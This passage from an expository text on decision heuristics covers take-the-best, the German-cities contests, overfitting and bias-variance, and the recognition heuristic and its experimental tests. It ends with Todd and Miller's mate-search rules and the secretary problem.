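3. Choose the city with the feature. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

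The full rule begins by checking whether the person has heard of both cities. In the 1991 version, the person kept searching unless they knew that the other city lacked the feature. Gigerenzer and Goldstein relaxed this requirement because experiments by Ulrich Hoffrage suggested that people stop sooner.

The table gives the cue values of four German cities, with the cues in order of validity.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Essen | Dortmund |
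|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | no | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
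| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no | no |

The first four cues do not distinguish Hamburg from Cologne. The fifth does, so the person chooses Hamburg after recalling ten of the 18 facts and never considers the licence plate cue, which favours Cologne. For Essen and Dortmund, the search ends at the third cue, soccer, and the person wrongly chooses Dortmund, which had 599,000 inhabitants to Essen's 627,000.

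The simplest alternative that uses every cue is *tallying*, or counting each city's features and choosing the city with more. All four cities in the table have five features, so someone who tallies has to guess in both pairs. Berlin and Munich have six features each, so tallying can't separate them either, although Berlin is the national capital.

In *weighted addition*, each cue counts in proportion to its validity. Hamburg scores 4.04 and Cologne 4.02, while Dortmund scores 3.83 and Essen 3.71, so the method makes the same two choices as take-the-best. Multiple regression, which Hammond's followers used to capture people's policies, here fits the weights to the actual populations and so accounts for the overlap between the cues.

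Take-the-best is *noncompensatory* because once a cue has separated the cities, no combination of weaker cues can reverse the choice. The other three methods let weaker cues together outweigh a stronger one. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote that rules like take-the-best will rarely pass a test of "reasonableness", but they did not run such a test.

### The contest on German cities

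Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a competition, asking colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best. Simulated people used each method on all 3,403 pairs of 83 German cities. These people differed in how many of the cities they had heard of and how many cue values they knew, which gave 504 levels of knowledge, with 500 simulated people at each.

| Method | Correct, averaged over all levels of knowledge | Correct when all cue values are known |
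|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted addition | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Cues in random order | 64.7% | 67.4% |

The percentages are low because they include simulated people who had heard of few cities and mostly had to guess. Two other methods, which counted a missing feature against a city, got only about 62% right. They sometimes chose a city that the simulated person had never heard of, and the gap disappeared when the researchers prevented this.

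The contest was practically a tie. Gigerenzer and Goldstein awarded it to take-the-best because it needed only 5.9 pieces of information on average, and the others needed all 20. (The 20 are nine cues for each city, plus whether the person had heard of it.)

The last row of the table shows a variant called the Minimalist, in which people try the cues in random order and choose by the first that separates the cities. Its judgements can be circular, and so incoherent, but it was only about one percentage point less accurate than take-the-best.

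In another variant, Take The Last, people begin with the cue that settled the previous question. In an early run, it beat every other method by about 10 points. The researchers had presented the pairs in a fixed order, comparing the largest city with each of the others, then the second largest, and so on, so a cue that had just favoured the larger city was likely to do so again. When they repeated the contest with the pairs in random order, the advantage disappeared. The order of the problems is therefore part of the environment, and a researcher can create a good fit between rule and environment without noticing.

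The 1996 contest is weak evidence about prediction. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated both the regression weights and the cue order for take-the-best from all 83 cities, including those the simulated person had never heard of, and then tested the methods on the same cities. Testing on the same data usually favors the method with the most adjustable parameters. On the other hand, regression was fitted to the cities' populations, so Berlin's 3.4 million people had a large influence on the weights, although the task was only to pick the larger city. Just before publication, Gigerenzer and Goldstein noticed that regression did slightly better when it predicted the cities' ranks.

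### Twenty environments

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested prediction in 1999 on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, including the German cities. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. They used *cross-validation*, estimating the weights or the cue order from one half of the objects and testing them on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages.

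| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 | Correct on the data used for learning | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression described the known cases best, but it lost nine points on new ones, while the other methods each lost four. It had *overfitted* the first half of the data, meaning that its weights reflected accidental features that did not recur in the second half.

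Similar results had surprised statisticians in the 1970s, when Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights predict nearly as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. When Dawes presented this at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him it was impossible. But those studies had cross-validated only the regression, whereas the 1999 contest cross-validated both methods.

Ten of the 20 data sets came from a regression textbook, so the researchers had not picked problems obviously unsuitable for regression. But they did not draw the environments at random from a defined population, as Brunswik would have wanted. The three-point lead over regression is an average for these 20 data sets, and we cannot tell from the contest how often a person will meet a problem of the same kind.

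### Weights that make the other cues irrelevant

Take-the-best can match a weighted sum for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. City A has a yes on only the first cue, and city B has a yes on the other three. A scores 1 and B scores 7/8, so the weighted sum picks A, as take-the-best does, though tallying favours B by three to one.

This holds for every pair. Let the first cue that separates the two cities have weight wᵢ. The worst that can happen to the city it favours is that all the later cues go against it, so its lead in the weighted sum is at least

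wᵢ − (wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + …).

With the weights above, this is never less than 1/8. Whenever each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, the weighted sum and take-the-best give the same answer for every pair, so no linear method that uses those weights can beat take-the-best.

Real weights need not fall so steeply, and validities used as weights almost never do. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that controls the steepness by raising each validity to a power before adding up the cues. A power of zero makes all the weights equal, which is tallying, a power of one gives weighted addition, and a high power gives take-the-best. With validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the last two cues together outweigh the first at a power of one (1.5 against 0.9),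 but the first narrowly outweighs them at a power of four (0.656 against 0.650). The model came from a system in which language models propose theories and test them on volunteers, and it is meant to describe people's choices, whether or not those choices are accurate.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that take-the-best is the best possible method if two conditions hold. The first is that the cues are independent, meaning that once we know which city is larger, knowing one cue doesn't help us predict another. A cue with validity v then favours its city with odds of v / (1 − v), and the odds from different cues multiply. The second, called the *odds condition*, is that each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all the cues after it, so that it outweighs them even if they all point to the other city. Validities of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.67 meet the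 odds condition, because their odds are about 11.5, 3 and 2, and 11.5 is greater than 3 × 2 and 3 is greater than 2.

The German cities are far from meeting the condition. The odds for the exposition cue are about 10, and the odds for the seven cues below it multiply to more than 700. If the cues were independent, someone who saw all seven favor the other city should choose that city despite the exposition cue. Neither theorem therefore explains why take-the-best did so well on the problem on which Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tested it.

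### Dominance and overlap

Part of the explanation is that the cues rarely conflict in ways that matter. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Munich dominates Cologne because it has all of Cologne's features and is also a state capital. When one option dominates, every method with positive weights gives the same answer.

A weaker condition, *cumulative dominance*, is enough to make the methods agree if their weights fall in the order of the cues. Go down the list of cues and keep a running count of each city's features. If Hamburg's count is sometimes ahead of Cologne's and never behind it, Hamburg dominates Cologne cumulatively. Let Dᵢ be Hamburg's lead after cue i, and let the weight after the last one be zero. Hamburg's lead in the weighted sum is then

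(w₁ − w₂)·D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)·D₂ + … + wₙ·Dₙ.

No term can be negative when the weights fall, and at least one is positive, so Hamburg wins whatever the exact weights are.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein printed the cue values of every city, so we can count how often one city dominates another. The 13 cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants form 78 pairs. One city dominates the other in 17 pairs and dominates it cumulatively in another 54, and the two cities have identical cue values in three. In the remaining four, the choice depends on how steeply the weights fall. Take-the-best picks the wrong city in 13 of the 78 pairs. In 12 of these, including the pair Essen and Dortmund, any weights that fall in the order of validity give the same wrong city. Most of the errors thus come from the cues, and more careful weighting would not have prevented them.

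These are only the largest cities, and they resemble one another. All of them are on the Intercity line, for instance. But the computer scientist Özgür Şimşek looked at 51 natural environments in 2013 and found that dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights were all common. This also explains why the results in the 1996 contest were so close, since the scores of methods that agree on most questions cannot differ by much.

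Cues can also overlap. Suppose a cue with a validity of 0.85 favours city A, and three cues with validities of 0.80 favour city B. If the three are independent, their combined odds are 4³, or 64, against less than 6 for A, so B is the better choice. But if the three always agree because they are copies of the same information, they count only once, with odds of 4, and A is the better choice. Take-the-best then correctly chooses A, while tallying and weighted addition choose B because they count the same evidence three times.

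Regression can in principle tell these two situations apart, because it estimates how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Goldstein doubted that overlap was the main reason for their result, since the nine city cues are only weakly correlated. In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth suggested, as a rule of thumb, that equal weights do well when the cues explain at most half of the variance in the criterion, when the cues overlap, and when there are no more than ten objects per cue. The city cues together explain 87% of the variance in population and overlap little, yet tallying kept up with regression.

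### Bias, variance and noise

If the weights are steep or one city dominates, take-the-best and regression can at most agree, so neither condition explains how take-the-best could do better on new data. To explain that, we have to consider how much a method's predictions depend on the particular cases used to fit it.

Let f be the true value of something that we want to predict, such as the average temperature in a city on a given day of the year. What we observe is f + e, where e is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². We learn from a sample of past observations and predict g. A different sample would have led to a different g, and m is the average of g over all possible samples of the same size. The error of one prediction then has three parts:

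(f + e) − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e.

To get the expected squared error, we square this and average over all samples and all noise. The products of different parts drop out, because m − g and e each average to zero and the new noise has nothing to do with the old sample. What remains is

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (g − m)² + σ².

The first term is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the method is off on average. The second is the *variance*, which is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. The third is the noise, which no method can reduce.

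Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, of degree four, best predicted the other days. They then repeated the exercise for an invented location, where they set the true temperature curve to be a polynomial of degree three. A degree-two polynomial is biased because it cannot match that curve, but it predicted better than a degree-ten polynomial, which can. The degree-ten polynomial was right on average across samples, but it was far off in most of them because it fitted the noise.

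Regression shows why flexible methods do poorly with small samples. When it estimates p weights from n cases, its variance over those cases averages pσ² / n, where σ² is the variance of the unavoidable noise. With nine weights, this adds 45% to the noise at 20 cases and 1% at 900. A rule with fixed weights has no variance, but suppose its squared bias is 0.1σ². The two methods are then equally accurate at 90 cases, where 9 / n equals 0.1. A person with fewer cases would do better with the fixed rule, even though it is biased and regression is not.

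Investment provides an extreme example. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how best to divide money between assets, but he divided his own retirement money equally. Victor DeMiguel and two colleagues compared this equal split, which needs no data, with 14 optimising methods that based their estimates on ten years of data. Across seven investment problems, the equal split ranked first of the 15 on one measure of returns, second on the amount of trading required and fifth on a measure of return relative to risk. None of the optimising methods was consistently better.

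Take-the-best does not escape variance altogether, since a person has to learn the order of the cues. But an error in estimating a validity does no harm unless it changes the order, whereas every error in a regression weight changes the sum. (For choices between two options, which are simply right or wrong, bias and variance do not add up as neatly as in the formula, but the same trade-off exists.)

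Gigerenzer and Brighton traced the advantage of take-the-best by comparing it with a "greedy" version that accounts for overlap between cues. The greedy version starts with the same cue, but recalculates the validity of each later cue using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It fits known data better, but its estimates become less reliable down the list because they are based on fewer and fewer pairs. Someone who has learned about 20 cities has only 190 pairs, and if the first cue separates 57 of them, 133 are left for ranking the second cue and fewer still for the third. On the German cities, the greedy version predicted worse than plain take-the-best and about as well as much more elaborate methods.

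The two versions also competed in two artificial environments. In the first, every cue was as closely related to the criterion as a yes-or-no cue can be, the cues differed in how many pairs they separated, and take-the-best won. In the second, the cues were independent and noncompensatory, as the first theorem requires, but take-the-best lost to the greedy version. In both cases the difference came almost entirely from variance rather than bias. The theorem is therefore a weaker guide than it appears, because it identifies environments in which take-the-best has no bias, but not how quickly a person can learn to use it there compared with other methods.

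### Against learning algorithms

Ordinary regression is a fairly weak competitor when data are scarce. In 2003 Nick Chater and three colleagues tested take-the-best against a neural network, two methods that compare a new case with remembered examples, and the decision-tree program C4.5. All four can represent relationships that a weighted sum cannot. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, on the German cities, take-the-best matched or beat them when the learning sample contained up to 40% of the cities and fell behind when it was larger.

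But Chater and his colleagues had tested every method on all 83 cities, including those in the learning sample. When the sample was large, the methods had already seen most of the test cities, so the test rewarded memorising. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with cross-validation. Take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size, and he found the same pattern in most of 20 data sets. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) stress that its lead over such methods is most dependable when the learning sample is small.

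This is strong evidence that the rule's success extends beyond comparisons with regression, but it does not show that flexible methods lose in general. There are only 83 cities, so even the largest learning sample was small by statistical standards. As samples grow, the variance of every method shrinks and its bias stays the same. The more accurate of two methods can therefore change with sample size, and a comparison at a single size may be misleading.

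### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make the most serious challenge in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*. They accept that simple rules predict well but dispute the reason, arguing that it never helps to discard information if one can give it less weight instead. In Bayesian inference, a person starts from a *prior*, the beliefs held before seeing the data, and revises it as the data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data change it.

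Tallying corresponds to one such prior, which treats every cue as certain to point in the right direction and expects all the weights to be small and about the same size. If this expectation is weak, the data soon override it and the result is close to regression. A stronger expectation gives a compromise between equal weights and the weights that fit the data best. When it is extremely strong, the data hardly change the weights, which stay equal, and adding up equal weights is tallying. The weights are tiny, but only their relative size affects a choice.

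Take-the-best requires a different prior, that cues do not overlap. Suppose that two cues correlate with the criterion at 0.6 and 0.5 and with each other at 0.8. Regression weights them in a ratio of about ten to one, because the second cue adds almost nothing to the first. Someone moderately convinced that cues do not overlap might use half of the measured correlation between them, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 to one. Someone completely convinced ignores the 0.8, which gives a ratio of 1.2 to one, and the importance of each cue then depends only on how well it predicts by itself. Take-the-best ranks the cues this way, and the person then decides by the first cue that separates the options.

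Parpart, Jones and Love showed that tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian models as the prior becomes infinitely strong. When they varied the prior's strength in simulations, intermediate models predicted better than the heuristics at one extreme and ordinary regression at the other. On this evidence, the heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments, and they would do better if those assumptions were less rigid.

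This agrees with Gigerenzer and Brighton's account of why simple rules beat regression, but it undermines the stronger claim that less information can be better than more. A strong prior also reduces variance while adding some bias, and Gigerenzer and Brighton mention ridge regression, which shrinks the weights for this reason. The 1996 and 1999 contests compared ignoring the overlap only with estimating it and using the estimate at full strength. Including a method that gave the estimate partial weight would have been a fairer test of whether information hurts.

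A drawback of the intermediate models is that someone has to decide how strong the prior should be. A statistician can try many strengths and keep the one that predicts best on held-out cases. Someone who knows a handful of cities can't do this reliably, and would also have to recall every cue and do the sums. For that person, take-the-best may be the better choice even though a more accurate method exists. Gigerenzer and Brighton had hoped to show that this trade-off between accuracy and effort was unnecessary.

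## Choosing the city one has heard of

Take-the-best begins by checking whether the person has heard of both cities. That step became a separate rule after an experiment gave an unexpected result. Critics had objected that the Konstanz students' confidence matched their accuracy only because the city questions were easy. In *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, Hoffrage (2011) describes his attempt to answer them around 1990. To test the theory of probabilistic mental models, he needed an easy set of questions and a hard one, both drawn at random. He gave 56 students 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of American cities with matching population ranks, and expected the American pairs to be much harder. The students got 75.7% of the German pairs right and 76.0% of the American ones.

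The students had never heard of many of the American cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall in *The recognition heuristic* that for days the research group could not think of a mental process that would produce as many correct answers from less knowledge. Then Anton Kühberger, a colleague in Salzburg, pointed out that the students could use their ignorance, because a city they had never heard of was probably small. The 1991 theory had already listed familiarity as a cue, but nobody had noticed this implication. Since Kühberger's explanation came after the results, it had to be tested in new experiments.

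Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, turned the idea into the *recognition heuristic*: if you recognise one of two objects and not the other, infer that the recognised one has the higher value on the criterion. Recognising an object here means having come across it before. The rule gives no answer if the person recognises both objects or neither, and it works only if recognition is correlated with the criterion. They measure this by the *recognition validity*, α, which is the share of pairs with exactly one recognised object in which that object has the higher value. It is calculated like a cue validity, but it depends on what the person has heard of as well as on the environment. For Chicago students judging German cities, α was about 0.80. Among 20 residents of Berlin, it averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities and 0.64 for the ten largest seas.

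### From population to newspapers to memory

Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that people come to recognize large cities because newspapers write more about them and readers remember the names they meet often. They counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles from 1985 to 1997 that mentioned each of the 83 German cities, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They did the same for American cities with the German weekly *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

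| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| Population and number of articles | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Number of articles and share of people who recognise the city | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and share of people who recognise the city | 0.60 | 0.66 |

If newspapers were the only link between population and recognition, and the relationships were linear, the correlation between those two would be the product of the other two correlations: 0.55 for the German cities and 0.62 for the American ones. The actual figures are only slightly higher, so the data fit the proposed chain well. Recognition also follows newspaper coverage more closely than it follows population. Essen and Dortmund are large but got little coverage, and Americans recognized them about as rarely as the coverage would suggest.

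A firm can exploit the same chain by buying recognition through advertising. Goldstein and Gigerenzer cite the clothing company Benetton, whose advertisements showed a dying AIDS patient and a corpse in a pool of blood but gave no information about the clothes. The campaign's designer said it made Benetton one of the five best-known brand names in the world.

### How knowing fewer names can help

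Suppose that a test consists of all possible pairs from N cities, and that a person recognises n of them. Each pair is then of one of three kinds. In n(N − n) pairs the person recognises one city and is right with probability α. In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs they recognise neither, and guess. In the remaining n(n − 1)/2 pairs they recognise both and have to use whatever else they know, which gives the right answer with probability β, the *knowledge validity*. The expected share of correct answers is

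f(n) = [α·n(N − n) + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β·n(n − 1)/2] / [N(N − 1)/2].

With 100 cities, an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.6, someone who recognises 60 of the cities faces 2,400 pairs with one familiar name, 780 with none and 1,770 with two. They can expect 1,920 + 390 + 1,062 = 3,372 correct answers out of 4,950, or 68%. Someone who recognises all 100 has to rely on knowledge every time and can expect only 60%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a *less-is-more effect*.

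When the person who knows 60 names learns one more, 39 cities remain unknown. In the pairs that match the new name with one of these, recognition replaces a guess, which adds 0.3 of a correct answer per pair, or 11.7 in all. But in the 60 pairs that match the new name with a familiar one, the person must now rely on weaker knowledge instead of recognition. This loses 0.2 per pair, or 12 in all, so the 61st name does slightly more harm than good. If β were at least as high as α, these pairs would bring no loss, and another name could never hurt. When α is higher than β, learning the last name always hurts, because there are no unknown cities left for it to help with.

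The formula assumes that α and β stay the same however many names a person learns. To relax this assumption, Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote a program that learned German city names in order of their fame among Chicago students and used take-the-best when it recognised both cities. When the program also learned each city's exposition and soccer cues, it did worse with all 83 names than with 23. With all nine cues, this disadvantage nearly disappeared.

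### What the original experiments found

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 Chicago students to compare the largest German cities two at a time and to mark the ones they had heard of. When students recognised only one of two cities, they chose it 90% of the time on average, and no student chose it less than 73% of the time.

The students may also have used other knowledge, because what people know about famous cities usually suggests that they are large. In a second experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught 21 other students facts that counted against some well-known cities. The students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities had top-league soccer teams, and that a city with a team was larger than one without in 78% of pairs. They also learned that four well-known cities had teams and that four others had none. The researchers then paired well-known cities that had no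 team with cities the students did not recognise. The students chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases, or 92%, and 12 of the 21 did so every time.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer concluded that people use recognition in a noncompensatory way, but the contradicting information was weak. After the lesson, five of the remaining 22 cities still had a team, so an unknown city had one with a probability of 5/22, or 23%. The probability that the unknown city was larger was therefore only

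0.23 × 0.78 + 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.56.

A student who carefully weighed both pieces of evidence would still have chosen the recognised city if he or she thought that recognition was right more than 56% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people value recognition, and poor evidence that they ignore everything else. (According to a correction notice, the studies overlap with some that Goldstein and Gigerenzer had published elsewhere, so the two publications do not count as separate evidence.)

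Hoffrage had earlier tested 60 students in Salzburg. When they recognised only one of two American cities, they chose it 84% of the time. The figure was 91% when they knew something more about the city and 80% when they knew only its name. In those name-only cases, they were right 60.0% of the time, but would have been right 64.4% of the time if they had always chosen the recognised city.

### Whether people rely on recognition alone

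Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, objected that most people who have heard of Berlin also know that it is large. To separate recognition from knowledge of size, he paired small towns near Stanford University, such as Sausalito, with invented names such as Heingjing. When participants knew the real town, they judged it the larger only 37% of the time. In a second experiment he used places that are famous for reasons other than their size, including Chernobyl and Timbuktu, and students chose these slightly more than 40% of the time.

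Pachur, Todd and colleagues, including Gigerenzer and Goldstein, reply in their 2011 review *The recognition heuristic* that the rule is meant for people who have to infer the answer, whereas someone who knows that Sausalito is tiny can deduce that almost any other city is larger. They add that the invented cities belong to no reference class, so the recognition validity is undefined. This is a reasonable account of what people do, but it narrows the theory. In 2002 Goldstein and Gigerenzer had written that the heuristic predicts the choice of the recognised object even if a person recognises it for having a small value.

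Oppenheimer had also anticipated this reply. He argued that if people have to look at what they know about each city before deciding whether to use the rule, they are no longer judging by a single cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein now distinguish two steps, recognising an object and evaluating whether recognition is a good guide to the question. They cite evidence that recognition comes first and that people can then use other knowledge to override it. For example, people follow recognition more often under time pressure. The two-step version fits the data better than the original rule but is less simple, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein admit that nobody yet understands well how the evaluation works.

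In 2004, Ben Newell and David Shanks made names familiar by repeating them during the experiment, and told participants the values of other cues. Participants followed recognition much less than in the city studies. Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that the rule applies only to names that people know from outside the laboratory and to cues that they have to recall. The first restriction makes sense, because recognising a name that an experimenter has just repeated is no evidence about the world outside. Yet Goldstein and Gigerenzer had themselves made names familiar, by showing the names of American cities to 16 residents of Munich over four weeks. When participants had to choose between one of these names and a completely new one, they chose the repeated name 74% of the time. Perhaps the names had become familiar so gradually that participants no longer knew why they recognised them.

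Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth ran a stricter version of the soccer experiment in 2006, with German participants, American cities and a stronger cue, whether a city has an international airport. Participants chose the recognised city 98% of the time when they had learned that it had an airport, 95% when they had learned nothing about an airport, and 82% when they had learned that it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people treat recognition as one cue among several. Gigerenzer and Goldstein obtained the individual results and found that, even when the airport cue contradicted recognition, 17 of the 28 participants chose the recognised city in at least 31 of 32 cases.

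The averages show that not everybody relies on recognition alone, and the individual results show that a majority chose as if they did. But someone who weighs every cue will also choose the recognised city each time if they give recognition so much weight that the airport never changes their choice. Choices alone cannot distinguish this person from one who ignores the airport. The same applies to a 2008 study by Pachur and two colleagues, in which about half of the participants always chose the recognised British city although they had learned up to three cues against it.

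Benjamin Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Rüdiger Pohl approached the problem in 2010 with a *measurement model*, which estimates from people's choices how often they use recognition alone. If someone does so, they should choose the recognised city equally often whether or not it is really the larger one, because the rule gives them no way to tell. Any difference must come from other knowledge. In simplified form, let r be the probability of relying on recognition alone, and b the probability that other knowledge points to the right city. A person then chooses the recognised city

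- with probability r + (1 − r)·b when it is larger, and
- with probability r + (1 − r)·(1 − b) when it is smaller.

The two probabilities add up to 1 + r. They were 82% and 76% in an earlier experiment by Hilbig and Pohl, so the estimate of r is 0.58. People in that experiment followed recognition about 79% of the time, but by this estimate they relied on it alone only 58% of the time. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl estimated r at between 62% and 76% across several data sets.

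This is the best estimate so far of how often people ignore other knowledge, but it can be too low. If people relied only on recognition and pressed the wrong key one time in ten, both probabilities would be 90% and r would be 0.8. Hoffrage adds that a handful of pairs in which somebody knows for certain that the recognised city is small can produce the difference between the two probabilities. He calculated that five such pairs in 2,000 would have been enough to change the result in his data.

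Gigerenzer and Goldstein complain that critics who say people weigh cues have never tested a model of how they do it. When Julian Marewski and his colleagues tested five such models in 2010, none predicted people's choices better than the recognition heuristic. In a study of political candidates, however, agreement with the heuristic fell from 87% to 73% when one cue contradicted it. The heuristic may therefore be the best available model of most people's choices and still be wrong about a sizeable minority of them.

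### How often less is more

In their first demonstration, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked only whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans answered correctly, as did all of the Germans, though there were only about a dozen of them. In 2009 the BBC asked its listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, and 82% in London got it right, against 65% in New York. These pairs were hand-picked, however, and as with the tricky quiz questions, a researcher can choose pairs that make either group look better.

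The effect is much weaker on whole tests. When 52 Chicago students judged the 22 largest cities of each country, they scored 71.4% on the German cities and 71.1% on the American ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer note that knowing some answers for certain works against the effect, since a student who knows the three largest American cities in order and guesses on the other questions gets 63%. In the Munich experiment, accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3% over the four weeks, consistent with the predicted loss from learning new names. With 16 participants, the drop was just significant on a one-sided test.

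In 2010 Pachur examined ten data sets in which α was higher than β, as the formula requires, and found mixed evidence for the effect. One reason was that in many of these data sets, people who recognised more objects also knew more about them, so β rose with n instead of staying constant. Even a small rise can remove the effect. If the person who recognises all 100 cities in the earlier example had a β of 0.7 instead of 0.6, she would get 70% right and beat the person who recognises 60. Some critics count the missing effects as evidence that people do not use the heuristic, but Pachur's simulations show that the effect can be absent even if they do.

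Torsten Reimer and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos showed in 2004 that, in theory, the advantage of recognising fewer cities is larger when several people decide together. In their experiment, one member of a group of three sometimes recognised only one of the two cities, while the other two members recognised both and favoured the city the first did not know. Most of these groups chose the city the first member recognised.

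*A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022) objects that comparing cities is such a mundane task that it is hard to know whether the results apply to situations with deeper uncertainty. Sports forecasts answer part of this objection, because nobody can know the results in advance. Name recognition among German amateur tennis players, who had heard of only about half of the men at Wimbledon, predicted 72% of the matches, while the official rankings and the seedings predicted between 66% and 69%. A second study of Wimbledon found much the same. But in the 2004 European soccer championship, laypeople's recognition would have predicted 71% of the matches, while rankings based on past performance predicted 85% or more.

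### Where recognition is uninformative

Recognition is a poor guide to a quantity when people talk about both its high and low extremes. Pigeons are well known because they are common, and pandas because they are rare. Newspapers also report on both common diseases and deadly ones, which tend to be rare. A recognised infectious disease is more common than an unrecognised one only about 60% of the time.

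People follow recognition less when it is a less reliable guide. In a 2006 study by Pohl, recognition of Swiss cities had a validity of 0.86 for their population and 0.51 for their distance from Interlaken, a town near the centre of the country. Participants chose the recognised city 89% of the time when asked about population and 54% when asked about distance. Across 43 experiments and conditions that Gigerenzer and Goldstein collected, recognition validity correlated at 0.57 with how often people followed recognition. People also override recognition for single items. When leprosy, which most participants knew to be nearly eradicated, was paired with a disease they had never heard of, they judged the unknown disease more frequent 85% of the time.

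People adjust their use of recognition only coarsely. Pachur and two colleagues asked people how well their own recognition predicted the size of British cities. The average estimate, 0.71, matched the true average, but the correlation between each person's estimate and their actual recognition validity was −0.03. People seem to know which kinds of question recognition is useful for, but not how useful their own recognition is. They can also fail to notice an unusual selection of items. When Pohl used a set of mountains for which recognition was hardly better than chance, participants still chose the mountains they had heard of.

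Hoffrage's Salzburg students misjudged the effect of a change in the environment. Half compared cities from the 75 largest in the United States, and the other half compared cities from the 32 largest. The validity of recognising a city and knowing something about it was 88% in the larger set and 78% in the smaller one, but students estimated it at 71% for the larger set and 76% for the smaller. When the pairs were drawn at random, students working with the smaller set were overconfident by 12 points, while those working with the larger set were slightly underconfident. Because these pairs were random, tricky questions cannot explain the overconfidence, so it is also a problem for the theory of probabilistic mental models.

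## Searching for a mate and Todd's adaptive toolbox

After his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler methodically investigated 11 candidates for a second wife in two years. His friends urged him to marry the fourth, who had high status and a tempting dowry, but she refused because he had kept her waiting too long. He married the fifth in 1613. *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion* (Todd and Miller, 1999) begins with Kepler because his problem differs from the city questions. Someone comparing Hamburg and Cologne has both options at hand and only has to look for information, whereas someone looking for a mate meets the options one at a time, can seldom return to a person they have passed over, and may be refused.

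### Passing over the first 37%

Statisticians know a simplified version of this task as the secretary problem or the dowry problem. A sultan tests his chief advisor by presenting 100 women to him in random order. The advisor may marry the woman with the highest dowry if he picks her, but is beheaded if he picks anyone else. He hears one dowry at a time, must accept or refuse at once, and doesn't know in advance how large dowries can be. His best policy is to let the first 37 women pass, remember the highest dowry among them, and choose the next woman whose dowry exceeds it.

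To see where the 37 comes from, suppose that he passes over the first k of N women. The woman with the highest dowry is equally likely to stand at any position. If she is at position j, somewhere after the first k, he reaches her only if he has not already chosen someone else. That requires the highest of the j − 1 earlier dowries to have been among the first k, which has a probability of k / (j − 1). Averaging over all positions gives approximately

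probability of success = x · ln(1/x), where x = k / N.

The probability of success is greatest, at about 37%, when x is 1/e, which is also about 37%. Any x between 30% and 50% works about as well.

### Settling for a good partner

The sultan's rule that only the best will do is a strange one for marriage, so Todd and Miller asked what happens to a searcher who would be happy with a good partner. They simulated 100 candidates with values from 1 to 100, in 10,000 random orders, and varied the share that the searcher passes over before choosing. In these satisficing rules, which they call Take the Next Best, the best person passed over sets the aspiration level, and the searcher chooses the first later candidate who exceeds it. If nobody does, the searcher settles for the last candidate.

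| Aim | Best share to pass over | Result | Result of the 37% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the single best candidate | 37% | 37% succeed | 37% succeed |
| Find someone in the top tenth | 14% | 83% succeed | 67% succeed |
| Find someone in the top quarter | 7% | 92% succeed | 72% succeed |
| Avoid the bottom quarter | 3% | under 1% end up there | 9% end up there |
| Get the highest average value | 9% | 92 | 81 |

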